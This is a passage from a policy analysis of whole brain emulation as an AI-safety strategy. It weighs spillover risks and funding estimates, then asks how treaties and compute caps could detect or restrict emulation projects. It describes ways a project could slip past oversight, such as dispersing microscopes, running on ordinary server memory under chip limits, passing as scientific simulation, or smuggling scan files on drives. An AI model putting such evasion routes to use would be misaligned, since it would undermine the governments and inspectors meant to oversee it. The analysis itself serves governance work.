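Emulation research could also teach engineers how brains work without producing an emulation. Bostrom considers the neuromorphic AI they might then build more dangerous than either emulations or AI designed from scratch. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and therefore harder to align with chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that a faithful copy of a decent person would have.

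Eth accepts this ranking and plots it as a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. Safety falls at first as designs take on more of the brain's messiness, then rises steeply near the far end because a close copy of the brain also copies human values. Eth considers emulation the safest option, while Bostrom leans towards synthetic AI, mainly because of the second transition.

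| Route | What could make it safer | What could make it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic AI | Its builders choose the architecture, and there may be only one transition | Someone has to specify or teach human values from nothing |
| Neuromorphic AI | Some likeness to human thinking | Messy design without reliable human motives |
| Emulation | Human values, if the copy is faithful enough | A second transition follows, and the research may yield neuromorphic AI first |

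The curve was a reasonable guess in 2017, but its left side depends on synthetic AI being tidy. Today's models are large networks that nobody designed by hand, so they are probably closer in messiness to neuromorphic AI than Bostrom or Eth assumed.

Spillover can easily cancel the benefit of having emulations first. If the risk is 20% for synthetic AI, as before, 14.5% in total for emulation followed by AI, and 40% for neuromorphic AI, then promoting emulation reduces the overall risk only if the chance of ending up with neuromorphic AI instead is below about 22%. Since Bostrom thinks neuromorphic AI would probably come before even a crude emulation, his reluctance to promote the research makes sense on his own assumptions.

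Eth's answer is for researchers to develop nanoscale neural probes, which emulation needs more than neuromorphic AI does. These tiny devices would sit inside a living brain and record chemical and electrical activity within individual cells, across whole circuits. Neurons compute inside their dendrites and axons and communicate through about ten common signalling chemicals and some 200 less common ones, and slices of a dead brain can't show any of this happening. Neuromorphic designs require only the general principles, and engineers can invent substitutes for what they don't understand.

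The probes would also help neuromorphic AI to overtake synthetic AI, which is the opposite of what Eth wants. He replies that emulation and neuromorphic AI are likely to arrive at about the same time, because they rely on much the same science, while synthetic AI may arrive much earlier or much later than both. Suppose synthetic AI is due in 2050, neuromorphic AI in 2060 and emulation in 2062. If the probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by five years and emulation by ten, emulation arrives in 2052 and neuromorphic AI in 2055, both still after synthetic AI.

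The argument is clever, but it depends heavily on whether the probes would speed up emulation more than brain-inspired AI. An instrument that let scientists watch a brain learn would be extremely useful to anyone trying to copy its way of learning, and because the probes don't exist, there is no evidence that they would help emulation more. It is also uncertain whether emulation needs them. Shiu's fly model did well without them, although it could not learn, and watching living synapses would matter most for emulating learning.

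Eth also explains why he would rather speed up the safer technology than slow down the dangerous one. Far fewer people work on the safer technology, so each extra researcher makes a bigger difference. Commercial interests would oppose calls for a slowdown, which might persuade only the most careful developers to stop.

### Partial emulations

A more recent essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, takes Bostrom's worry about spillover much further. Its author would welcome a true human emulation, which might improve its own mind and then help to protect humanity from dangerous AI. The objection is to everything that comes before. The argument goes roughly like this:

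1. An emulation would help only if it could do something important that AI can't yet do.
2. Some parts of the brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so researchers will reproduce some of its abilities long before they can reproduce all of them.
3. AI developers can take these partial emulations, or the methods for making them, and scale them up and train them.
4. A project that gets anywhere from 5% to 95% of the way therefore makes AI more powerful without providing a trustworthy human mind.

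On a broad definition, a partial emulation is anything that captures some aspect of what makes brains powerful, even a very accurate long-term model of one neuron. A mouse emulation is a clearer case. The team that made it might see it as harmless practice for emulating a human, but someone else could copy the emulated cortex, make it many times larger and train it on whatever they liked.

Filling gaps with machine learning makes this worse. A team that can't measure how some kind of neuron changes over a day could train a flexible network to replace it until the whole model works. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift as its inhuman learning rules changed it. Training finds a part that works much more easily than it finds the part a human has. This shortcut did no harm in Lappalainen's model of fly vision, but in a human emulation the parts that differ might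 include the person's conscience.

The author considers three ways to avoid the problem. One large, secret project could do all the work, but a programme that needs many specialists over many years would probably leak. A team could copy the brain without trying to understand it, but it would still have to build and test small pieces, and anyone who can copy a whole cortex can copy part of one. Or the team could leave out the slow chemistry of learning. That would withhold the most dangerous knowledge, but the emulation could not form new ideas or lasting memories, and the author thinks a human mind that works for only a minute at a time would be about as useful as a language model.

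How long an emulation must stay faithful to be useful is an open question. In the comments on the essay, one reader suggested having many short-lived copies hand work to one another. The author was very doubtful that copies lasting two minutes or half an hour could solve hard problems, found five to ten hours more plausible, and thought a month would probably be enough. An emulation that lasts a month needs working update rules, so building a useful one requires the kind of research the author fears most.

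Readers also questioned whether AI companies need help from brains. One said that the companies were improving their models quickly anyway, so the leak would make no difference unless a government banned AI research. The author replied that this removes the reason for wanting an emulation. If a human brain still has a decisive ability that AI lacks, then a project that puts it on a computer makes that ability available to AI developers. Another objection was that researchers can already read every number inside a language model and still have no good theory of how it thinks, so a copied brain might be just as hard to understand. That is a fair reply to the fear that copying will yield insight, but a developer doesn't need a theory to enlarge a copied cortex and train it.

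Brain research has contributed little to recent AI, so there is little historical support for the third step of the argument. The author agrees, and says this is because nobody has got very far with emulation yet. That may be right, but it leaves the argument without a past case to test it on. At least one company, Flourish, could provide such a case. It has $500 million in funding and wants to use detailed brain data to discover what one of its neuroscientists calls the brain's "core algorithm".

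### Mapping wiring without learning how brains learn

The best reply concerns a narrower kind of research, mapping the brain's wiring. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues that such mapping would help AI safety much more than it would help anyone build powerful AI. In his theory, the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the much smaller hypothalamus and brainstem produce the innate drives that steer this learning, including whatever makes people care about one another.

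Byrnes wants scientists to work out the brain's drives first and its learning algorithms as late as possible. If they work out the algorithms first, engineers could build a brain-like AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. He thinks neuroscience is now heading toward that order, because nearly all researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and the regions that work with it.

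A wiring map is much more useful for studying the hypothalamus and brainstem than for studying the cortex. In the cortex, it mostly shows what an animal has already learned, like the settings of a trained network, and little about how the animal learned it. Scientists also already have a lot of data on the cortex. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand small groups of neurons with different functions, and Byrnes estimates that specialists characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Maps could show which groups are worth studying first.

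This is a good argument for mapping, but it rests on a theory of the brain that other neuroscientists might dispute. Understanding human drives would help only if engineers could build something similar into an AI, and today's leading models don't have the architecture Byrnes has in mind. The map may also come too late. In 2023 he hoped for a complete human connectome in the 2030s, and he now mentions 2040, 2050 or later.

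Byrnes considers getting emulation before AI desirable but unrealistic, because the people trying to emulate a brain would learn enough about its algorithms for somebody to build brain-like AI first. If a human connectome were already stored on a computer by then, he thinks the two might arrive at nearly the same time. Even then, emulation could take years longer, because AI developers can substitute an artificial part wherever knowledge is missing, while an emulation's builders have to reproduce the original.

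Byrnes has since joined the discussion of the net-harm essay. He agrees with its main claim about projects that aim at human emulation but defends connectomics as an exception, which the essay's author partly accepts. They differ over how much extra AI progress to risk for a better chance of making AI safe. The author thinks funders have a poor record of telling helpful projects from harmful ones, and compares them to used-car buyers who can't identify the good deal that is probably on the lot. Byrnes answers that past failures are a reason for suspicion, but that someone still has to look at the particular project.

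Connectomics projects are fairly easy to assess individually. A funder can ask which brain region a team will map and whether it will also study how synapses change. A programme to map the human hypothalamus and one to discover the cortex's learning rules might both be described as emulation research, but on the arguments of Byrnes and the essay, only the second deserves serious alarm.

### How much $100 million would hasten AI

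According to a rough estimate in the 2026 memo, the harm from spending $100 million on emulation research now would be that advanced AI arrives about a day sooner. The calculation multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by the share of relevant neuroscience that the money would buy.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
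| $100 million as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| How much sooner AI arrives | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

In the central case, 3% of 7% is 0.21%, and 0.21% of a year is 0.8 days. By the memo's own reasoning, this is the whole effect, however far away AI is. A longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute, but it also makes $100 million a smaller share of total spending, and the two cancel out. The memo's table contradicts this by labeling the figure as days "per year of AI timeline", which suggests that the effect would be ten times as large if AI were ten years away.

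The 3% estimate comes from two comparisons. Neuroscience clearly influenced perhaps a fifth of the major innovations in deep learning over its whole history, about 5% over the last 15 years, and almost none over the last five. Companies also spend $100–200 billion a year on AI research, while neuroscience on how brains compute gets $2–4 billion. If neuroscience contributed much more to AI progress than its roughly 2% share of the spending, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding more of it. The author's most likely value is zero, and the average is higher only because neuroscience might contribute more.

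The 10% case assumes a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience reveals something fundamental that speeds AI up by five years, an average of one year per decade.

To calculate the spending share, the memo estimates that relevant neuroscience receives $1–2 billion a year, half the figure used in the other comparison. With $3 billion instead, the central estimate falls to about 0.4 days. A more serious weakness is that the method treats emulation funding like other neuroscience funding. The net-harm essay rejects this on the grounds that an emulation project would target the parts of the brain that AI developers might want. If $100 million had even a 1% chance of producing a discovery that hastened AI by five years, the expected effect would be about 18 days.

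The memo and the essay also differ in scale. The memo is about spending $100 million, while the essay is about a project that makes serious progress towards a human emulation, which would probably cost tens of billions. Someone could consistently think that the smaller sum would do almost no harm and that the larger project would be dangerous.

### The case for investing

In 2023, some people thought emulation might still arrive in time. That May, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, brought together thirty researchers near Oxford. They included veterans of the field such as Sandberg, Koene, Hanson and Hayworth, as well as people working on AI and AI safety, one of them from OpenAI. The organisers reasoned that software based directly on human brains would be aligned with humans from the start, and that if researchers could speed up its development enough,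 its presence might reduce the danger from unaligned AI.

They said this would work only if AI does not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort can greatly accelerate emulation, and the acceleration does not create other serious risks or ethical problems.

Some speakers were very optimistic. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years. He proposed that a team could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million, about a fortieth of the $4 billion estimated earlier for the microscopes alone. More than three of his five years have passed, and even a mouse brain is still out of reach. Dalrymple, whose forecast for the roundworm had been too hopeful, presented a ten-year plan that combined expansion microscopy with experiments on lab-grown tissue, and suggested that AI could fill in some of the missing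 parameters. The net-harm essay warns against filling gaps this way.

Participants voted for the best project proposals. The first prize of $3,000 went to a survey of methods for imaging neurons. The second, $2,000, went to a plan to find the simplest set of neurons that someone could upload and then check for a stored memory. The third, $1,000, went to a map of ways that brain-computer interfaces might help AI safety, which doesn't involve emulation. The first two projects are sensible places to start because they would show whether the method works and would give AI developers very little help.

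### The case against, and the value of a halt

The memo argues that even a successful project would be of little use. Copies of trusted people would cost far more than either biological workers or AI. Researchers who want to study human values can interview living people without destroying their brains, and language models have already absorbed a great deal of human moral reasoning. Building a safe superintelligence from an emulation would require everyone else to stop improving synthetic AI while the emulation's builders caught up.

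The memo finds value in speeding up emulation research in one scenario, a worldwide halt to AI development that lasts long enough for someone to finish an emulation. Even then, finishing sooner helps only if the halt collapses just before the emulation would otherwise have been ready. A small head start is unnecessary if the halt is permanent and too little to help if it collapses at once.

Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the emulation takes T months to build, and earlier funding saves Δ months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is about:

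h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is highest when h is 1/T, which means the halt lasts on average as long as the work takes. The author assumes that AI researchers would do most of the work after the halt began, and that $100 million spent beforehand would save them 0.3 months out of 12. That gives a best case of 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%, which the author lowers to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

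Three further guesses complete the estimate: a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, a 10% chance that governments could sustain a halt, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of existential catastrophe if the emulations arrived in time. Multiplying everything gives:

0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 3 in a million

That might be a reasonable use of money. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, $100 million would save 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,000 each. The author calls the investment "probably not cost-effective" because other ways of reducing AI risk may achieve more for the same money, but thinks a first $10 million might be worth spending.

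But the memo doesn't subtract the harm of hastening AI, which it treats as negligible because AI would arrive only about a day sooner. The benefit is also very small. At the central estimate of 0.8 days, the harm exceeds the benefit if an extra year of preparation for AI would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.14 percentage points. Many people who worry about AI think a year would reduce the risk by much more than that. So on the memo's figures, spending $100 million on emulation to reduce AI risk may do slightly more harm than good.

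All these inputs are guesses, and some could easily be off by a factor of ten. If the chances of a halt and of emulations being useful were each 30% instead of 10%, the benefit would be nine times as large. But a year is probably too short to build the first human emulation, and allowing three years would cut the best-case value to a third.

### What AI's lead changes

AI is so far ahead of brain emulation that most of the reason to race to develop emulation is gone. The safety benefits Bostrom considered come from having emulations before superintelligent AI, and extra funding that saves weeks or even years can't close a gap of decades. Foresight's first condition, that AI should not arrive extremely soon, looks much harder to meet than it did in 2023.

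AI's lead over emulation also weakens the argument that emulation research does more harm than good, which assumes that brains have some important ability AI still lacks. If synthetic AI soon matches people at everything, a partial emulation will reveal little that AI developers can use. A whole emulation could add only a human character, which they would have no commercial reason to steal.

A halt to AI development would make both arguments strong again. Emulation would have time to catch up, and governments might badly want minds they had more reason to trust. But with ordinary AI research forbidden, anyone who wanted more powerful AI would also have good reason to look for ideas in brain science. The essay's author fears that emulation research would then become a legal way to discover new AI algorithms and would undermine the halt. (Whether limits on AI computing would also stop emulations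 is a separate question, taken up below.)

The memo's author considers the brain's update rules the most valuable thing to fund in advance, since no emulation can work for long without them and almost nobody is studying them. But they are also the part of the brain most likely to interest someone building a better learning machine, so the research that does the most to bring a human emulation closer also carries the most risk if the emulation never arrives.

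A funder can reasonably support maps of brain wiring, comparisons of imaging methods and attempts to emulate worms, flies and young fish. This work has scientific value whatever happens with AI, and it would settle how much detail an emulation needs. A multibillion-dollar effort to find the human brain's learning rules is much harder to justify while AI development continues, because it would probably finish too late to help. If AI development were halted, the effort might be worth making, but only with prior agreement on who could see the results.

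People who want emulation mainly to go on living have less reason to hurry if their brains can be preserved. One commenter on the net-harm essay hopes emulation will revive people whose brains have been preserved, but doesn't expect this until after the most dangerous period of AI development. If preservation keeps the necessary information intact, a brain can be stored for decades, and its owner has a strong interest in the world getting through the dangerous period safely.

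## What governments could see and restrict in an emulation project

A halt to AI development, or a rule about who may see the results of brain research, works only if governments can detect violations. Bostrom's 2014 argument that emulation depends more on equipment and AI more on insight suggests that emulation would be easier to police. Almost nobody has written about how to govern emulation research, so most of the comparisons below are inferences from the costs and quantities given earlier and from existing work on governing AI.

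### Six points of comparison

The table compares a human emulation with the synthetic AI that Bostrom thought in 2014 might arrive by surprise, and with the synthetic AI that companies actually build.

| | Human emulation | AI from a single insight, as imagined in 2014 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible signs before success | Animal emulations, bulk orders for microscopes, a large laboratory | Possibly none | Huge data centres and steadily better public models |
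| Groups able to do it | A few governments or very rich companies | Anyone with the right idea | Perhaps tens of organisations |
| Cost of the first success | Probably tens of billions of dollars | The price of a home computer | Billions of dollars a quarter for a leading company |
| Supply choke points | Chips with fast memory, and people who can preserve a brain well | None | Advanced chips |
| How fast new ideas cut the cost | Quickly for tracing neurons, slowly for laboratory work and memory | The idea is the whole cost | About 13-fold a year for running a model of given ability |
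| Cost of copying afterwards | Low for the file, but thousands of chips for each running copy | Almost nothing | Low for the file, and perhaps 8 to 16 chips for each running copy |

The animal emulations may never appear if neuron modelling is the last technology to mature, and a government would then have only the equipment to go by.

Frontier AI is one of the most expensive projects in the world. The AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions, so a government looking for very large spenders would probably notice either kind of project.

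The numbers of people involved are also similar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier models. Zanichelli and colleagues think that no more than about 5,000 people work on brain emulation, even counting neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. An intelligence agency could get to know most of either group. A multibillion-dollar emulation programme would also have to recruit many more people, and some of them would tell outsiders about it.

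Emulation and AI therefore both now need a lot of hardware, but they still differ in the kind of equipment they need and in how quickly better ideas make that equipment unnecessary.

### Chips, microscopes and preserved brains

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms. Chips are detectable, because frontier AI needs thousands of them in large buildings that use a lot of power. They are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. They are quantifiable, because anyone can count them and measure their speed. Only a few suppliers can make them.

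Sastry and colleagues rate chips highly on all four properties. They did not consider microscopes or brains, so the ratings in the other two columns are inferences.

| | AI chips | Microscopes | Preserved brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Medium, and low if the project spreads them out | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium, because many laboratories already own them | High until someone scans the brain |
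| Quantifiable | High | Medium, because the tissue preparation matters as much as the machine | Medium, because they are easy to count but hard to grade |
| Few suppliers | High | High for multi-beam electron microscopes, low for light microscopes | Low for brains, higher for good preservation |

A computer for a human emulation would be easy to notice because of its power use. A system with eight H100s uses 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues, so the 43,800 H100s needed to hold every synapse would use about 56 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American households. The supply chain is also narrow. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only ASML produces.

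But smugglers evade controls on chips. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest they moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At about $31,000 each, that sum would buy 96,000 H100s, which together have enough memory for two emulations. Even after finding a data centre, inspectors need the owner's records or access to the machines to learn what its chips are computing.

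Microscopes are harder to judge. A one-year scan with expansion microscopy would require 16,000 light-sheet microscopes. Manufacturers probably make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year, so people across the industry would hear about an order that size.

A careful project could avoid placing a single large order for microscopes. Chips that train an AI model usually have to sit close together because they exchange data constantly, but each microscope works alone on its own block of tissue. A project could therefore put 200 microscopes in each of 80 laboratories and collect the images afterwards. It could also spread the scan over ten years, which would require 1,600 microscopes at a time and about 120 laboratory workers. A large medical research institute could accommodate that without attracting much attention.

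Export rules can restrict chips by their speed, but a similar limit on microscope resolution would miss expansion microscopy, which works with fairly ordinary microscopes. It would also be hard for a government to cut off the supply of microscopes, because a team can build a light-sheet microscope from lasers, cameras and precision stages that many companies sell.

A better measure might be the volume of human brain tissue that a laboratory images finely enough to trace its wiring. A government could require a licence for anything above 1,000 cubic millimetres. That is less than 0.1% of a brain but a thousand times the largest sample so far, so ordinary research would not be affected. Inspectors could check data storage as well as microscopes, because imaging 1,000 cubic millimetres would produce about an exabyte of uncompressed data.

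A preserved brain fits in a small container and looks much like any other specimen in a brain bank. Its custodian can easily keep it from others, which makes it excludable, and only one team can scan it because scanning destroys it. But brains are not scarce, and a project that needs only a generic emulation could use almost any healthy one.

Good preservation is scarcer. It has to begin around the time of death, before the brain's fine structure decays, and an inspector can't tell from the outside how well the technicians did it. A government could plausibly license the organisations that do this work. It would have the most control over a project to emulate one particular person, because the project couldn't get that brain from anyone else.

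### What better ideas can remove

Algorithms improve much faster than laboratories do. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to the 13-fold yearly fall mentioned earlier. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) compares this with other technologies, including DNA sequencing, which is the most useful comparison for scanning because it is laboratory work that machines came to do in bulk. The price of sequencing took about a year to fall by as much as AI's does in three months.

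Brain mapping has progressed even more slowly. Its cost per neuron fell by an average of about 12% a year between the 1986 roundworm map and recent zebrafish work, though AI has probably sped up the decline recently.

How fast AI is getting cheaper depends heavily on the measure. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that quality-adjusted posted prices roughly halved each year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because models that reason at length use more tokens. Roodman's measure tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. It is more relevant to governing AI because a government needs to know when a small group will be able to afford what only a large company can now.

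These prices are all for running a model. For training, Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^21, which sixteen H100s could do in little more than a day. Frontier AI would still need enormous data centres, because companies would keep building larger models, but a small laboratory could reach today's level of ability.

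An emulation's memory requirement can fall much less. The savings described earlier reduce it from 5 petabytes to 1 at best, and only if the builders delete many of the synapses. At the threefold rate, AI training achieves a fivefold reduction in about 18 months, but the emulation's builders can make one only once.

An emulation would also be much harder to run on consumer hardware than an AI model. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. A consumer card with 32 gigabytes of memory would hold less than one hundred-thousandth of a 3.5-petabyte emulation.

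The memory requirement restricts faithful copies of an emulated person much more reliably than distilled imitations. A small network trained to imitate the person would run on far less hardware, and someone who only wanted the person's skills might not care that it was an imitation.

The first emulation would also require laboratory work. Even if researchers discovered a better neuron model, they would still have to preserve and scan a brain. By contrast, an AI company with a better training method can test it right away on chips it already owns.

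### Ordinary tools and open data

Governments would probably struggle to control emulation by restricting laboratory equipment and supplies. Hospitals, universities and drug companies use the same microscopes, gels and antibodies to study cancer, dementia and infection. Restricting them would slow a great deal of medical research to prevent something that may be decades away. Chip controls have drawbacks too, but large clusters of AI chips have a much narrower set of users.

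Much of the necessary knowledge is also public. Scientists often publish their connectomes, and Zanichelli and colleagues released all the data behind their report for others to use. Sastry and colleagues point out that information is hard to control once published. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Open research makes a secret emulation project much smaller. Public laboratories would already have mapped flies, fish and mice and published what worked, so the secret part might be only the human scan. A government looking for years of preparation would see a healthy academic field, with nothing to show which group, if any, intended to copy a person.

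AI could also reduce the laboratory work. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced less than the digital parts by 2030, which supports the idea that laboratories will remain a bottleneck. But it also expects strong incentives to speed up whatever physical work limits progress. Robots could replace most of the 1,200 people working on a one-year scan. The project would then have fewer potential whistleblowers, but someone would have to build many unusual robots for it.

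Better optics would help a secret project even more. If light-sheet microscopes were ten times as fast, the ten-year scan would need 160 of them instead of 1,600. Physics doesn't obviously rule this out, and manufacturers would have good medical reasons to develop faster microscopes. The number of microscopes is therefore a useful sign of such a project for the next several years, but a poor basis for a permanent rule. Limits on tissue volume would hold up better as microscopes improve.

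Emulation looks easier to detect in advance than an AI breakthrough that needs only an algorithm, but not clearly easier than frontier AI, whose data centres appear in satellite images. However, emulation's physical requirements should last longer. If AI efficiency keeps improving, governments may eventually lose the ability to police AI by monitoring chips, while a faithful emulation would still need a scanned brain and petabytes of fast memory.

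### After the first scan

Before a scan exists, a government can watch the laboratory, the brain and the computers. Afterwards, anyone with the file needs only the computers.

Suppose the finished model takes up 3 petabytes. Moving it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take:

3 × 10^15 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 2.4 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 28 days

A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 27 minutes to steal. The emulation's owner therefore has a much better chance of catching a thief. A month of heavy outgoing traffic is easy to spot, and limiting the connection to 1 gigabit a second would stretch the theft to nine months.

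The raw images are even harder to steal. At 1.2 zettabytes, they would take about 30,000 years to send over the same connection, or about 240 years if the thief compressed them by a factor of 128. A thief would want the finished model instead, so the most important place to guard is where software turns the images into a model.

An insider could avoid the network by carrying the data out on hard drives. A hundred 30-terabyte drives hold 3 petabytes and fit in a small van. Guards can search vans, but they would have to catch every attempt, and a theft might go unnoticed because the original file would still be there.

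The thief would then need computers to run the stolen emulation. A stolen AI model can run on a small number of chips almost anywhere, and Sastry and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find every computer that holds a copy. Running the emulation with all its synapses would take about 44,000 H100s or 12,000 B300s. Several AI companies and governments own that many chips, but hardly any criminals do. A government that had lost control of the file could still ask the owners of large data centres what they were running.

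This protection weakens with time, because a thief can keep the file until computing gets cheaper. If the cost of suitable computing halves every three years, then in 30 years a machine equal to 44,000 H100s will cost what about 43 of them cost today. *Superintelligence 27* lists this as a drawback of faster hardware progress, which makes it harder to limit how much computing a machine intelligence can get. A scan stolen in 2050 could still be usable in 2080, when a medium-sized company might be able to run it.

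A leaked scan would also expose the person it came from. It might contain their memories, including other people's secrets, and the person could not change these as they would a stolen password. Anyone with the scan and enough chips could run a copy, question it, then restart it from the same saved state with no memory of the conversation.

One possible safeguard is to encrypt the scan and divide the key among several institutions, so that none can open it alone. Sastry and colleagues discuss similar shared control for risky AI training runs. Encryption would protect the file in storage, but a computer has to decrypt the emulation to run it, and whoever operates that computer might be able to copy it. The institutions would therefore have to trust the operator as well as one another.

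Once a brain has been successfully scanned, governing emulation becomes much more like governing AI. More groups can then pursue emulation, because they need to be able to equip a large data centre rather than scan a brain. Restrictions on microscopes or preserved brains have no effect on a scan that already exists.

### Whether a cap on AI computing would stop emulations

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a good test because it contains exact numbers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. Their draft sets up a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main limits:

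- **Training:** developers must report any run above 10^22 operations and get it approved. The draft bans runs above 10^24, and further training of existing models above 10^23.
- **Chips:** any cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.
- **Research:** members may not allow prohibited research, which can include work on much more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

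The draft defines AI broadly, as a computational system that does things requiring abilities such as cognition, planning or learning. An emulation would qualify. But the draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters by some method of search or learning. Reading synaptic strengths from a scan measures them without optimising anything, so a team with a perfect scan could in principle create a human mind without a training run.

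A team would probably have to adjust some parameters until the model's firing matched recordings from brain tissue. That is optimisation, so it would count towards the draft's thresholds, but nobody can say which ones it would cross without a reliable estimate of how many operations it would take.

A faithful emulation also keeps learning while it runs. If inspectors treated that as training and counted every operation, an emulation running at 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s would reach the monitoring threshold in 3 to 9 hours and the ban threshold in 12 to 39 days. If they counted only the work of changing synapses, perhaps 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, it would reach the ban threshold after nearly two years. The draft doesn't settle which count is right, because its definitions are meant for systems that developers train first and then run.

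The limit on chips is much more effective. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. An emulation with all its synapses needs about 2,700 times as much, and even the most heavily pruned version needs about 780 times as much. Under the agreement, a human emulation would therefore have to run in a declared facility.

A human emulation would be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, and a human emulation would need far more than that. They think clusters below 100 H100s could be quite hard to find, so a mouse emulation, at 40 to 60, might escape notice even though it would break the 16-H100 limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the limit would push mouse emulation out of most universities. A fly emulation would fit on one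 chip and be legal.

The memory rule counts only memory attached to AI chips, so a team could get around the limit by keeping the emulation in ordinary server memory and holding the servers' combined speed below that of 16 H100s. Even if the servers reached their full theoretical speed, the emulation would run 19 to 63 times slower than a living brain, and in practice it would probably run far slower. That might satisfy someone who wanted to preserve a relative, but it would be useless for building a workforce.

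### What inspectors would find

An emulation inside a declared facility might confuse the inspectors, whose main job under the draft is to make sure nobody is doing prohibited training. They could look at power use and network traffic, rerun a sample of the owner's declared work, or restrict the chips' numerical precision to separate AI from other computing.

A running emulation doesn't look much like AI training. Its calculations are sparse, and some may need 32-bit numbers, so it could easily pass for a scientific simulation. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting all non-AI computing from the controls. That exemption would protect weather forecasters, but it could also cover an emulation that its owner described as neuroscience.

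Limiting the speed of connections between chips would be a stronger check. The draft lets inspectors require slower connections because training needs much faster links than running an existing model. An emulation needs fast links too. In the worst case, each of a neuron's 2,000 synapses is on a different chip. If neurons fire once a second and each message takes 8 bytes, each of the 43,800 chips must send about 250 gigabits a second. Putting connected neurons on the same chip would reduce the traffic, but the chips would still have to exchange signals thousands of times a second to keep up with a living brain.

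The draft also requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors can't establish that the chips are staying within the rules. This default is useful because an emulation project would have to explain what it was doing, which is probably the best a general rule about AI could achieve.

### Scanning under the agreement

None of these limits would stop anyone from preserving a brain, imaging it and tracing its neurons. The draft doesn't mention microscopes or brain tissue, though its commentary names connectomics as a field that the coalition might restrict later if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

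Tracing would not break the training limit either, because it mostly uses already trained networks. Tracing a human brain with one of the less compute-intensive methods, at perhaps 1,000 operations per voxel, would take about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s could do that in two to three years at full speed, though the project would also need storage for the images.

A team could therefore have a complete model ready when the agreement ended. The draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving. Other members could use that time to make sure the country had no means of building superintelligence, but they could only take the scan into account if they knew about it.

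The ban on better chips might hold emulation back more than the training limit would. If the coalition stopped chip designers from improving performance and efficiency, an hour of emulated work might keep costing thousands of dollars, and companies would have little reason to run millions of emulations.

The coalition could close the gap on scanning without a new treaty. Its technical body can change what counts as restricted research, subject to a veto by the United States or China, and its director can make emergency changes that last 30 days. It can also make exceptions for medical technology, and a brain model for studying epilepsy or dementia would have a strong claim to one.

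Other proposals would cover emulations more directly. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes an international agency that would oversee both training and running AI, and lower the limits on computing power as algorithms improve. A limit on running would apply to an emulation however its builders obtained its parameters. But lowering that limit as AI becomes more efficient would restrict emulations especially tightly, because the computing power they need would hardly fall.

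A coalition that wanted to stop synthetic AI and still allow emulation would therefore have to write an exemption. It could approve particular scans, require each one to run in a declared facility, and cap the number of copies. Checking that number should be fairly easy, since every extra copy running at human speed would occupy thousands of chips that inspectors were already watching. Inspectors would find it much harder to count copies of a language model that needs only 8 to 16 chips per copy.

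## How present law would treat an emulation

Legislators wrote the present AI laws for synthetic AI, and none of the statutes discussed here mentions brain emulation. The laws on dying patients, donated bodies, laboratory animals and legal persons don't provide for it either. No court has applied any of these laws to an emulation, so most of what follows about their effect is inferred from their wording.

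### AI laws that depend on training

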